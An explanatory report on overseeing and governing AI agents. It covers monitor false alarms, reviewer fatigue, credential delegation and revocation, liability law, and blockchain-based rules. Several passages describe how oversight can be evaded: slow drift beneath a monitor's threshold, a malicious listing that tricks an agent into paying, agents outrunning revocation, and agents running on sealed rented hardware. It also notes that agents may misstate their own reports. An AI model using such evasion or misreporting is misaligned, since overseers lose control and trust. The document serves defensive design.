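| System | Unauthorised actions blocked | Violations detected during an action | Violations that continued unsafely | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No governance | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Safety checks inside each robot skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
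| Two-stage check before the action | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 38.3% |
| Full governance layer | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

The two-stage check blocked as many unauthorised actions as the full layer, but it could not address problems that arose after an action had begun. This difference is the strongest point in the study's favour, and it follows more from the design than from the percentages.

The 61.3% detection rate is weak evidence because it mostly reflects numbers that Qin and colleagues chose. They set the watcher's probability of noticing a violation at 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the environment, and those settings average 60%. The study also reports no rate of false alarms during actions, so it is unclear how often the layer would interrupt a robot that was working properly.

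Returning the robot to an earlier state succeeded only 53.3% of the time, partly because some actions can't be undone. A firm that uses an office agent can usually restore a file more easily than a robot can undo a collision, but the firm can't recall an email that a supplier has already read.

### Nine true alarms among a thousand

False alarms are a problem at a firm with few violations, even for monitors far more accurate than VIGIL. Suppose a large firm's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which ten are harmful. Its monitoring software flags 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

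- True alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Total: about 1,009

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is true. At 60 reviews an hour, reviewing them all would take about 17 hours, so one person on an eight-hour shift would get through less than half. The assumed false-alarm rate of 0.1% may be too low, since VIGIL's was 10%, though that was measured per run, not per action. For half the alarms to be true, the firm would have to cut its false-alarm rate to about 0.0009%, more than a hundred times lower, without missing any more harmful actions.

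Ranking the alarms by consequence helps even if the software gets no more accurate. Suppose 50 of the false alarms and six of the true ones concern actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. A reviewer who starts with those 56 alarms can check them all in under an hour and find six of the nine flagged harmful actions. The software can slow down the agents behind the other 953 alarms until someone has time to check them. Three harmful actions remain in that group, and there could be more if the firm has misjudged which actions are serious.

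Graded responses are useful because a weak alarm can still justify a cheap precaution. If nine alarms in 1,009 are true, an alarm about a $20,000 deposit represents an expected loss of about $178, assuming a harmful payment would lose the whole amount. A pause that costs $5 of staff time is worthwhile, but terminating the agent and losing $500 of work is not. An alarm about a web search that could waste $10 represents an expected loss of nine cents, so the firm should let the search continue.

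### When reviewers stop looking

A reviewer who dismissed all 1,009 alarms without reading them would be right more than 99% of the time, so the firm can't tell from a reviewer's accuracy whether the reviewer is reading them.

Reid and colleagues call this problem oversight saturation and describe how it develops. People come to trust the automated output and stop forming their own view of the task. Repeated requests tire them until they approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the skills they need to judge the work. This can go on for a long time before a serious failure gets through and exposes it.

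One remedy is to limit how many reviews each person handles in a given period, with separate limits for different levels of risk. When the alarms exceed the limit, the firm has to slow its agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. If a person can carefully read 150 alarms a day, the firm with 1,009 alarms needs seven reviewers. Many firms will dislike this, because the number of attentive reviewers then limits how much work their agents can do. But if a firm ignores the limit, it is paying for reviews that provide little protection.

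Reid and colleagues also recommend sorting actions by risk. Automated policy handles low-risk actions that the firm can reverse, while people review actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar, high-impact or directed at outsiders, and any in which the system has low confidence. Reviewers need the authority to pause an agent, withdraw its tools or reverse its work so that they can act on the problems they find. Reserving some decisions entirely for people helps them keep their skills.

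A firm can test its reviewers by inserting actions it knows to be bad into the queue and counting how many they catch, both during a normal shift and when they have plenty of time. If they catch 19 of 20 with plenty of time but only 12 during a normal shift, the workload is probably the cause. However, the test covers only the kinds of failure that someone thought to insert, so it can't show how reviewers would handle unforeseen ones.

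### Slow drift and fast damage

Software that keeps updating its baseline from recent behaviour can end up classifying bad behaviour as normal. Suppose it compares the number of emails an agent sends each week with the previous week's total and raises an alarm if the increase is more than 20%. An agent that sends 15% more emails each week never triggers the alarm, yet after 26 weeks it sends about 38 times as many as it did at the start.

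Drift can also happen unintentionally. Reid and colleagues describe how agents in a shared environment adapt to one another until their understanding of the task no longer matches what their principal meant. If a baseline had been drawn from the days the AI Village's agents spent hunting for a made-up contact list, it would have classed the search as ordinary work.

Comparing agents with a fixed reference, such as a written specification or their first month of approved work, makes slow drift easier to see. Reid and colleagues also suggest periodically checking the facts and terms that agents rely on against an outside source. A fixed reference produces more false alarms when an agent's job legitimately changes, and someone then has to update the reference. If that person copies in the agent's recent behaviour, any drift becomes part of the reference. Reading the agent's recorded reasoning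 does not reliably avoid this problem, because that record may not show what drives the agent's actions.

Fast, irreversible actions are a more serious problem for this approach, because gradual restriction works only if there is time to respond after the first unusual action. If the payments agent's first unusual action is to send the firm's whole balance to a stranger, the software has no earlier departures to score, and an alarm one second later is too late to stop the transfer.

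The firm therefore has to hold such actions until it has checked them, much as it would if a rule applied to every action. VIGIL's solver took an average of 0.27 seconds to check a run once the formal statements were ready, and the firm can delay almost any payment by that long. Gradual restriction is better suited to actions that the firm can reverse, or that do serious harm only when repeated, such as sending emails. To stop an agent from transferring the whole balance, the firm needs a limit that blocks the first attempt.

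## The case for making every agent answerable to someone

The manufacturer can restrict and monitor its own agents, but it has no such power over the agent it met on the marketplace, and it doesn't know who does. Supporters of identity and liability think a network doesn't need a single controller if every agent has a verifiable identity, limited authority, and a principal who bears the consequences of what it does. Each principal then has a reason to restrain its own agents, and anyone an agent harms knows whom to pursue.

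Road traffic already works in roughly this way. Nobody controls every car, but number plates and insurance let an injured person find the driver and recover some money. Rep. Gottheimer made this comparison in support of his Stop Rogue AI Act (IANS, *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*). In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare training an agent to behave well with teaching people to drive. They argue that agents from different owners also need the equivalent of traffic lights and number plates, which work no matter who trained the driver.

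### From a named person to a single action

The identity has to belong to a running instance, which is one copy of an agent working for a particular user with its own memory and tools. Two instances of the same product can work for different users and do very different things. Chan and colleagues propose an agent ID with a unique identifier for the instance and, where useful, certificates about its safeguards. An agent that starts sub-agents could give them a reference to its own ID, so that investigators could trace the sub-agents' activity back to it.

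The same prompt may lead an agent to act differently each time, according to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of technical standards, so behaviour can't serve as the identifier. Instead, the firm's systems give each instance a cryptographic key, and the instance proves its identity by signing messages with it. Many companies already do this for ordinary programs. But the usual method relies on knowing the machine where a program runs, as South (2025) explains in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards. The supplier can't inspect the manufacturer's machines, so it needs some other reason to trust the key.

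Someone then has to check who the principal is and link that person or company to the instance. The link does not have to be public. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name and reveal it only under agreed conditions, much as an internet provider can identify a customer in a criminal investigation.

Many agents now log in as their user, and the service can't tell the two apart. South recommends a delegation credential that names both the user who granted the authority and the agent using it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes building such credentials on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind "sign in with Google" buttons.

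Each delegation should only be able to narrow the authority it passes on. Suppose the finance manager lets the orchestrator spend up to $10,000 with approved suppliers until Friday. The orchestrator can let the payments agent pay one of those suppliers by Thursday, but it can't add a supplier or extend the deadline. If each A is the set of actions that one link in the chain permits, the last agent's authority is:

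effective authority = A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

An action is therefore allowed only if every link in the chain allows it. If the orchestrator mistakenly grants the payments agent $20,000, a bank that checks the whole chain still applies the $10,000 limit.

Limiting the authority passed on at each delegation does not limit total spending. If the orchestrator lets three sub-agents spend $10,000 each, together they can spend $30,000, even though none of them has more authority than the orchestrator. The firm also needs a shared budget and a system that tracks spending against it.

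South describes two ways to issue the narrower credentials. An agent can request one from a central server, which makes the credential easier to revoke later but adds delay. Or the agent can add restrictions to its own credential and hand over the result without contacting anyone. The second method suits networks that cross company lines, but the original issuer may not know how many restricted copies exist.

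The service that receives a request should recheck the requester's identity and authority at each privileged action. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommended this in May 2026, along with requiring fresh cryptographic proof of identity before each such action.

Finally, a signed record should connect the action to the agent and the person who authorised it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which South describes, has the user sign the general instruction and then the specific purchase. The agent can sign for a routine purchase itself if the purchase meets the user's conditions exactly.

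A signature shows who made a statement, but the statement may still be false. *AIP* (2026), which proposes an identity protocol for agents, acknowledges that agents sign their own reports of completed work, so a dishonest agent can misstate the result or the cost. A receipt signed by the bank would be better evidence of a payment than the payments agent's own report.

### A confused deputy in the purchasing team

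A confused deputy is a program that uses its own permissions to carry out a request from someone who lacks them. The manufacturer's search agent may read marketplace listings but may not pay anyone. Suppose it reads a malicious listing, comes to believe that the seller needs a $900 reservation fee, and asks the payments agent to send the money through the marketplace, which is an approved payee. The amount is well under the payments agent's limit, and the bank checks that agent's login, finds it valid, and pays.

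Every identity in this example is genuine, but checking only the last agent in the chain is a mistake. If the request had to carry the search agent's own credential, the bank or the firm's gateway could check whether both agents were allowed to make the payment. The payments agent may pay approved payees, but the search agent may only read listings, so the software would refuse the payment.

The agencies' joint guidance describes a similar attack on an organisation that gave its procurement agent broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker took over a minor tool that the agent used, then altered contracts and approved payments. All the actions came from a trusted agent, so the logs looked legitimate and the attack took longer to detect. An identity system that records only the final actor can make an attack harder to notice.

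Checking the full chain would not help if the malicious listing fooled the orchestrator, because the orchestrator is allowed to commission payments. The firm would then have to rely on its spending limit and its list of payees.

### How long a revoked credential keeps working

Under this approach, a principal stops an agent mainly by revoking its credential, but this can be slow to take effect. Many services check only whether a credential has expired, not whether the issuer has revoked it. Suppose an agent makes 40 calls a minute with a 60-minute credential, and the principal revokes it after five minutes. The agent can continue for the remaining 55 minutes and make another 2,200 calls.

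At 40 calls a minute, an agent can make at most 200 calls on a five-minute credential. If the firm revokes the credential just after the agent renews it, the agent can still make nearly all 200 calls, but it can't renew again.

| Arrangement for an agent that makes 40 calls a minute | Most calls after revocation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute credential, revoked after 5 minutes, expiry check only | 2,200 | One renewal an hour |
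| 5-minute credential, expiry check only | 200 | 12 renewals an hour |
| 60-minute credential, service asks the issuer once a minute | 40 | 60 queries an hour |
| 60-minute credential, service asks the issuer at every call | 0 | A delay on every call |
| Credential valid for 50 calls | 50 | A renewal every 75 seconds |

Shorter credential lifetimes create more work for the issuer. If a firm runs 10,000 agents, moving from 60-minute to five-minute credentials raises the load from about three renewals a second to 33. Issuer outages also do more damage. During a ten-minute outage, every five-minute credential expires, compared with about a sixth of 60-minute credentials if agents renew at different times.

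Live checks add a network request before each action. If one takes 50 milliseconds, the agent in the table spends two seconds of every minute waiting. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) calls this kind of delay acceptable in most cases. It also describes a stricter check, in which the service verifies every credential in the delegation chain. Revoking the orchestrator's credential then disables all sub-agents below it at once, but the delay grows with the length of the chain. With five credentials checked one after another, the agent would wait ten seconds of every minute.

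South favours limiting how many times a credential can be used, because a fast agent can do a lot in a few minutes. The limit works only if somebody counts uses across all services. If four services each keep their own count, a credential limited to 50 calls allows 200.

The manufacturer can use different arrangements for different tasks. It could ask its bank to make a live check on every payment, where a second's delay hardly matters, and let the search agent read public listings with an hour-long credential.

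### What revocation misses

Before its credential is revoked, an agent may have used it to obtain another one, start a job that runs by itself, or prepare a transaction that will complete without a further check. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking the first credential stops none of these. Its proposed protocol traces everything that came from the original authority and treats each item as open until there is evidence that it has ended. In the motor purchase, the finance manager would see the pending deposit listed as open until the bank confirmed it had cancelled the payment.

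Revoking a credential can also stop legitimate work. Suppose the payments agent serves both the purchasing orchestrator and the payroll department. If the firm revokes the agent's credential because of the motors, wages stop too. *VERA* (2026) notes that conventional certificate systems can revoke credentials but not individual delegations. It proposes signed evidence that would let a service reject the orchestrator's requests while still accepting payroll's.

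*Agent-ZTA* (2026) deals with the period before anyone has revoked anything. If the search agent sets off a security alert, the payments agent still has a valid credential, but letting it act on the search agent's requests may be unwise. The proposed system would link such alerts to the agents at both ends of a delegation and restrict the affected work.

South called revocation across such chains "largely unsolved" in October 2025, and the 2026 proposals are still research designs. *AIP* leaves revocation checks to a later version and relies on credentials that last less than an hour. An agent making 40 calls a minute could still make almost 2,400 calls before its credential expires. A firm also has to delete the identities of retired agents, because a revoked agent may stay registered and other systems may still trust it.

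### Standards that few have to follow

Most of the technical standards are unfinished. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) cites several Internet-Drafts from this year on agent certificates, delegation and revocation. Anyone can submit these working documents to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical rules. Existing protocols have gaps too. The Model Context Protocol originally had no authentication, and South criticises a later registration method that lets any program get credentials without being linked to an accountable person or company.

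NIST, the US standards body, proposed a project on agent identity and authorisation in February 2026. *AI Identity* reports that the project has flagged that delegation chains have no standard format. Until there is one, the manufacturer's bank may not be able to read a chain that the supplier's software produced.

Governments have mostly published advice. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, is voluntary. It recommends that organisations limit agents' powers in advance and keep humans meaningfully accountable for the agents. The joint guidance of May 2026 is also voluntary but more specific about identity. It recommends that each agent have its own keys, that organisations keep a registry of trusted agents and refuse any not on it, and that every delegation have an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.

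The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST turn similar ideas into national standards. Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office says that proof of who is behind an agent should be more than "a vendor's word", and that the standards would also cover how to revoke an agent's access at any time. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that NIST would have a year to write them. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, although the bill would push federal contractors to comply, so Gottheimer exaggerates when he says it "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country".

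The bill's sponsors announced its introduction on 9 September, but a week later WLRN still listed it as announced and not yet formally introduced. The House then recessed until after the midterm elections. Like the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill lapses in early January unless Congress passes it first.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act focuses on consumers. It would have NIST identify or develop open protocols for delegating and revoking consent and for verifying an agent's identity and actions, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Agents would also owe their users a duty of loyalty (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026). This duty could matter if a shopping agent steered its user towards sellers who paid the agent's provider.

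### Who is liable

An AI agent is not a legal person, so if it causes a loss, a court has to decide which people or companies should pay. Laws written for earlier software already cover part of this question.

The principal usually has to honour the agent's contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act also allows software to form contracts if its action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The supplier could therefore probably hold the manufacturer to the order for 400 motors, but it would need evidence, such as a signed delegation chain, that the negotiating agent was the manufacturer's.

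A company that puts an AI system in front of customers can be liable for what the system tells them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages. The decision doesn't bind other courts.

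Developers have more room to contest liability, though less than they used to. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of negligence. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates individuals for harm such as injury and property damage, so it would not help a company that had lost a $20,000 deposit.

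When companies deal with each other, their contract often determines who bears a loss. Software vendors commonly cap their liability, for example at a year's fees. If the manufacturer pays its vendor $6,000 a year and a fault in the vendor's software loses the whole $20,000 deposit, the manufacturer would bear $14,000 of the loss under such a cap.

Platforms can be liable when the party at fault is hard to reach. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for an exploding laptop battery that another company had sold through its marketplace. The case concerned a physical product, and it is uncertain whether a court would extend the ruling to a marketplace that admits a dishonest agent.

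A platform can also become liable by trying to correct a mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), an error at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led trading programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate, and Quoine then reversed the trades. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the reversal broke Quoine's contract with B2C2, the trader that had profited. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what its programmer knew. The programs in that case always gave the same output for the same input. It is unclear whose knowledge would count if a language model made the trades, because its output can vary for the same input and its developer may have had no particular trade in mind.

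The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects disputes over agents that follow ambiguous instructions, exceed their authority by mistake, or obey an attacker's hidden text. If a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books one that is far more expensive than they expected, a perfect record of the booking would not settle whether the user had authorised the price. Records are more useful in disputes over who did what, although tracing a failure to one agent among many can be difficult.

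### Known agents that behave badly

An identity shows who is behind an agent, but a fraudster can have one too. Certificates of good conduct are only as reliable as the body that issues them. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices but often failed to carry out the checks it claimed to make. One study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Dishonest sites had more reason to obtain a seal because they had more to gain from looking respectable.

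The attack on Hugging Face is a harder test, because it happened even though the agents belonged to a large, well-known company that could expect to answer for the damage. Verifiable identities might have helped afterwards, when Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents were responsible. But the agents used stolen credentials, which identify their rightful owners. Agent IDs would have helped only if Hugging Face had rejected every request that lacked one.

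Supporters can reply that accountability deters people over time, as companies learn the consequences of carelessness. It should work best on careless principals who have money and a reputation to lose.

### Operators who cannot pay

Liability gives a small operator too little reason to be careful. Suppose someone with $50,000 in assets runs an agent that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $2 million in damage. The expected damage is $2,000 a year, but the operator can lose only $50,000, so their own expected loss is $50 a year. They would not spend $500 a year on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though it would prevent $2,000 a year in expected damage, nearly all of it to others.

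Compulsory insurance could correct this. An insurer that covered the full $2 million would have to charge at least $2,000 a year, and it could offer a large discount to operators who installed the safeguard. Victims would also have someone to pay them. Gottheimer mentioned insurance when he compared agents with cars, but his office's summary of the bill includes no requirement to buy it.

Premiums are hard to set because agents are new and change every few months, whereas motor insurers have records of millions of accidents. Some insurers are limiting their exposure for now. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, so a firm's general liability policy may not cover its agents. Chan and colleagues suggest recording how often human overseers reject an agent's actions as one source of better data.

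Insurance also doesn't remove the risk of a disaster that costs more than the policy covers. If the agent in the example caused $200 million in damage, a $2 million policy would pay for 1% of it.

### Registries, privacy and newcomers

The registry in the joint guidance is an internal list. The manufacturer would record each of its agents, with the agent's key and approved role, and regularly compare the list with the agents actually running to help find orphaned agents. The Stop Rogue AI Act's sponsors also describe an inventory within each organisation. To find out who owned the marketplace agent, the manufacturer would need a registry that outsiders could consult, which raises more serious objections.

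South warns that the records that make agents traceable would also let companies follow a person's activity from one service to another. If the same ID appears when someone's agent books a clinic, applies for a loan and contacts a union, whoever combines the records learns a lot about that person. Chan and colleagues add that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers, and that attackers could use leaked records to pick valuable targets.

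Some designs collect more information than accountability seems to require. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) would store the owner's biometric credential in the agent's profile, so that the agent serves only its owner. If that credential leaks, the owner can't replace a fingerprint as they would a password. A less intrusive method, selective disclosure, lets an agent prove one fact without revealing the rest. The marketplace agent could prove that a registered company had authorised it to sell motors, while an intermediary kept the company's name in case of a dispute. South thinks fitting these techniques into existing standards and regulations remains a significant challenge.

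Registration could also favour established companies. A $5,000 verification fee, for example, would be trivial for a multinational but might keep a one-person business out of the market. Some of the Stop Rogue AI Act's supporters have a commercial interest in how agents are identified. Infoblox, which sells services for managing internet domain names, praised the bill for promoting standards built on the domain name system.

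Warner's bill, by contrast, is meant to help competition. CyberScoop reports that the draft would let users of platforms with more than 50 million monthly customers or subscribers choose an agent from any provider that meets the Federal Trade Commission's security and identity standards. A small provider that met the standards would then gain access to platforms that might otherwise exclude its agents. Whether a registry harms newcomers may depend mostly on whether registration gives them a right to offer their agents on such platforms.

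### Agents that never enrol

People who plan to misuse an agent have no reason to register it, but supporters of registration say that services can refuse agents without a valid ID. A criminal could still run an anonymous agent, but it could not use any bank, marketplace or payment service that required an ID. Services could block the agent without a government having to find it first, and honest operators would register because their agents would be of little use otherwise.

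Requiring agents to identify themselves works best where a service already knows its customers. A bank can demand a signed delegation chain for every payment made through its software interface. Chan and colleagues think that services which deal only with agents could require IDs fairly easily. It is harder for a public website, which also serves humans and ordinary programs without agent IDs. Tests to tell humans from software are unreliable, and an agent operating a web browser can look much like its user.

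Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, would let agents sign their requests to websites. South expects this could lead to a two-tier web, in which identified agents get access and anonymous ones face restrictions. Signatures help a site recognise only the agents whose operators want them recognised, so a site that wants to restrict the others still has to detect them.

Companies are already disputing whether agents must identify themselves to websites. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of disguising its shopping agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argued that the agent acts for the user and should have the same access as the user. If courts accept that argument, websites will have less power to require identification.

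Refusing anonymous agents can also disadvantage the service that refuses them. The manufacturer could tell its search agent to ignore any seller's agent without an ID, but it might miss the cheapest motors. A marketplace that turned anonymous agents away could lose business to one that accepted them, unless buyers valued the protection or the law required both to refuse. And refusal does not affect agents that deal only with services willing to accept them, including systems whose principal nobody can reach.

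## The case for rules built into shared infrastructure

Shutdown orders, lawsuits and registration rules need an identifiable person or company to apply to. If the agent that the manufacturer met on the marketplace has no traceable owner, there may be nobody to apply them to. Supporters of built-in rules would therefore put the rules into systems that the agent has to use, such as the payment system. For example, an escrow service that releases the money only after the motors arrive protects the manufacturer even if it never learns who is behind the seller's agent.

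A rule built into shared infrastructure applies to every agent that uses that infrastructure. A firm can similarly check each action against a policy, but only for its own agents. Hu and Rong (2026) argue in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* that for some AI systems, only rules built into shared infrastructure have any direct effect.

### Blockchains, wallets and sealed hardware

A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly. They follow a common procedure to agree on each new entry, so no single operator can rewrite the record or switch it off. Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, although some other blockchains have had several, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at universities and blockchain companies.

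Many blockchains also run programs called smart contracts. A smart contract can hold money and pay it out when certain conditions are met, without a bank. Its developers can make it unchangeable, but then they can't correct their mistakes.

Any person or software with the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend the money in it, so an agent can earn and spend money without a bank account in anyone's name. It can also rent computing power on markets such as Akash and io.net, where anyone may offer a machine and software matches suppliers with customers.

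Some rented machines contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of hardware designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading or altering the program inside. This can hinder overseers, although the owner can still unplug the machine. The hardware can also help overseers by issuing a certificate that proves which program it ran.

### Six layers and two failures

Hu and Rong divide an AI system into six layers, each of which can be more or less decentralised.

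| Layer | Most centralised | Most decentralised |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A vendor keeps the model on its own servers | Anyone can download, alter and share it |
| Training | One company's computers | Many strangers' computers, working together over the internet |
| Computing | A cloud company that knows its customers | Sealed hardware rented from strangers |
| Harness | The vendor's own software | Copies that anyone can modify, or that modify themselves |
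| Identity | A verified person stands behind the agent | No traceable person |
| Ownership | One person or firm can override the agent | Nobody can |

Decentralised training already exists, though it may be the least familiar of these. Participants trained Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, together over the public internet without having to trust one another.

According to Hu and Rong, decentralisation can defeat the usual forms of control by creating an accountability gap, where nobody can find a responsible party, or an incapacitation gap, where even a known responsible party can't alter the running system. An anonymous agent on an ordinary cloud account has only the accountability gap, because the cloud company can still stop it. Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service that kept running after a court sentenced its co-founder to prison, had only the incapacitation gap. Hu and Rong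 think that Spore.fun, an experiment with agents that pay for their own computing, has both. Making a company the legal owner of an agent, as some lawyers propose, would let a court fine the company but wouldn't help it halt the agent.

### From failed orders to built-in rules

Their argument has five steps.

1. An order or a law controls a system only if it reaches someone who can change what the system does.
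2. For some AI systems, no such person exists.
3. Orders and laws therefore can't control those systems.
4. A rule built into the infrastructure works whether or not anyone receives it or means to comply, just as a barrier between two lanes of traffic works on a driver who has never read the highway code.
5. Rules for those systems therefore have to be built into the infrastructure.

How many systems have nobody who can change them is an empirical question, and Hu and Rong give only a few examples. They accept that many systems are only partly decentralised, but argue that this is enough to defeat control. However, an agent needs a model, a machine and usually money all at once, so somebody who controls just one of these may be able to stop it. Hu and Rong say an agent under pressure could move from a cloud company to rented machines elsewhere. That depends on how quickly and cheaply it could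 move, which they don't measure. Allen and colleagues say the costs of decentralised and centralised AI still need to be compared more rigorously.

Orders and laws can exert some control over such systems. Sanctions sharply reduced the use of Tornado Cash because intermediaries complied with them, even though the sanctions could not stop its code from running.

The failure of orders does not prove that built-in rules would succeed. Those rules work only if someone installs them and agents need the infrastructure that contains them. Hu and Rong recognise that installing the rules takes people, and they point out that governments can still find the chip makers, blockchain developers and standards bodies who would do it. Their conclusion is then more about whom the law should address than about replacing law. This version is more convincing, and a legislature could act on it.

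### Four designs

Two of the designs are draft standards for Ethereum, a large blockchain that runs smart contracts. ERC-8004 covers agents' identities and reputations, and ERC-8183 covers payment for their work. AgentCity, from Ruan and Zhang, is a system of government for agents with different owners. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network of paid auditors.

| Design | Who detects a violation | Who decides | What the system enforces | What has been tested |
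|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 | Whoever supplies the ratings and checks | Whoever relies on them | No reputation or listing without registration | Hu and Rong cite no tests |
| ERC-8183 | An evaluator for each job | The evaluator | No payment without the evaluator's approval | Hu and Rong cite no tests |
| AgentCity | Monitoring software, analysis of votes, human reviewers | A panel of at least five people | Loss of deposit or reputation, or a freeze | Small pilots only |
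| TRUST | Programs, language models and human experts | A vote of the auditors | Refusal of the action; penalties for outvoted auditors | Accuracy of 72.4% on sets of questions |

ERC-8004 has three public registries, for identity, reputation and validation of agents' work. An agent can be registered without naming a person, so registration does not by itself identify anyone who could be held liable. Hu and Rong claim that the standard makes unidentified action impossible, but an unregistered agent can still use other contracts on the same blockchain. They concede that both standards govern only agents that enter the protocol.

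Under ERC-8183, the manufacturer would pay for the motors through a smart contract, which would hold the money until an evaluator approved the delivery. An optional add-on could block funding for the job if the seller's reputation was too low. Hu and Rong present this as an answer to the incapacitation gap, but it is only a partial one, because the agent keeps running when the contract withholds its payment. That might be enough for the finance manager, who could recover a mistaken deposit before the seller received it if the contract allowed cancellation.

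Both standards are drafts, and neither is widely deployed. An ordinary escrow company could also hold the money, so a blockchain is mainly useful when the two sides have no intermediary they both trust. Allen and colleagues say the cryptocurrency industry has not yet produced figures showing that its payment systems serve agents better than centralised ones.

### What a deposit can deter

A deposit can give a rule some force against an owner whom nobody can identify, because the system already holds the money. Suppose the marketplace requires a $10,000 deposit from every seller's agent, and a seller could gain $2,000 by taking a payment and sending nothing. The deposit deters a seller who cares only about money if:

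chance of detection × deposit forfeited > gain from cheating

With a 50% chance of detection, the seller expects to lose $5,000, so cheating doesn't pay. At 10%, the expected loss is only $1,000 and cheating does pay. The break-even point is 20%. At 5%, the deposit would have to exceed $40,000 to deter cheating, and at 1% it would have to exceed $200,000, which would exclude most small sellers.

Ruan and Zhang use nearly the same formula but include the share of the deposit that a cheater forfeits. If the marketplace takes only half of the deposit, the break-even chance of detection doubles to 40%.

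Wrongful penalties also matter. If the marketplace mistakenly takes the whole deposit in 2% of honest deals, an honest seller loses an average of $200 a deal, and sellers with thin profit margins would leave.

Cheap new identities make deterrence harder. Suppose an established seller who is caught would also lose $15,000 in future business. At a 10% chance of detection, the expected loss is 0.1 × $25,000 = $2,500, which is enough to deter the fraud. But if the seller can register a new agent for $50 and quickly win its customers back, the expected loss falls to 0.1 × $10,050 = $1,005. The new agent needs a deposit too, but the seller gets it back unless that agent is caught. Spreading the fraud over several identities may also make it harder to detect, because no single agent attracts many complaints. If this reduced the chance of detection to 5%, the expected loss would be about $500, a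 quarter of the gain.

### AgentCity's separation of powers

In AgentCity, agents make the rules for shared work, software carries them out, and people judge misconduct. A proposed rule needs at least five sponsors and a 60% turnout. Agents rank all the options, and software rejects the winner if it breaks a fixed limit, such as the budget. Otherwise, another program turns the winner into a smart contract. People write the basic rules, which agents can't change.

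Monitoring software compares each agent's work with its usual behaviour and freezes the task if the difference is too large. Other software checks for agents that rank proposals suspiciously alike, which could mean they are voting as a bloc. The human panel can then freeze an agent or confiscate part of its deposit.

In AgentCity, every agent must have a registered human owner, and its sub-agents inherit that owner. This does not close the accountability gap, because AgentCity admits only agents whose owners have come forward. The rule also depends on the registration check catching false names. New agents start with a reputation of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an owner whose agent has fallen to 0.2 would gain by registering it again under a false name.

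The evidence so far is thin. Ruan and Zhang designed an experiment to compare 200 agents under four sets of rules, but they had completed only small pilots with mock contracts when they described it. Their planned test of bloc detection has five agents submit identical rankings, which is the easiest kind of bloc to catch. They also calculate that the system would take in $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700 at its default settings, so people would have to adjust its fees to keep it solvent.

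### TRUST's auditors

TRUST's auditors would approve sensitive actions, such as payments and deletions, before an agent takes them. Programs check calculations and formats, language models check ordinary reasoning, and human experts review the hardest cases. Each auditor commits to a vote before seeing anyone else's. Huang and colleagues estimate that an audit takes 7.5 seconds without human experts and one to five minutes with them.

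Auditors also put up deposits. In one worked example, an auditor earns 6 units for voting with the consensus. An auditor with the lowest reputation who votes against it has a 50% chance of losing 8 units. The averages per vote are:

- Honest human who errs 30% of the time: 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3
- Auditor who always votes wrongly: −0.5 × 8 = −4

Honesty is therefore worth 7 units a vote, but the calculation leaves out bribes. Someone who wanted a fraudulent $20,000 payment approved might easily offer an auditor more than that. If enough auditors took bribes to decide the vote, their answer would become the consensus, so they would collect the reward as well as the bribe while the honest auditors risked the penalty.

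The paper also appears to miscalculate how well human panels perform. It considers five experts, of whom at least four must vote correctly, and assumes that 10% of experts are hostile and that honest ones err 30% of the time. It puts the panel's chance of success at about 85%. But each expert has a 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% chance of voting correctly, so the chance that at least four do so is:

5 × 0.63⁴ × 0.37 + 0.63⁵ ≈ 39%

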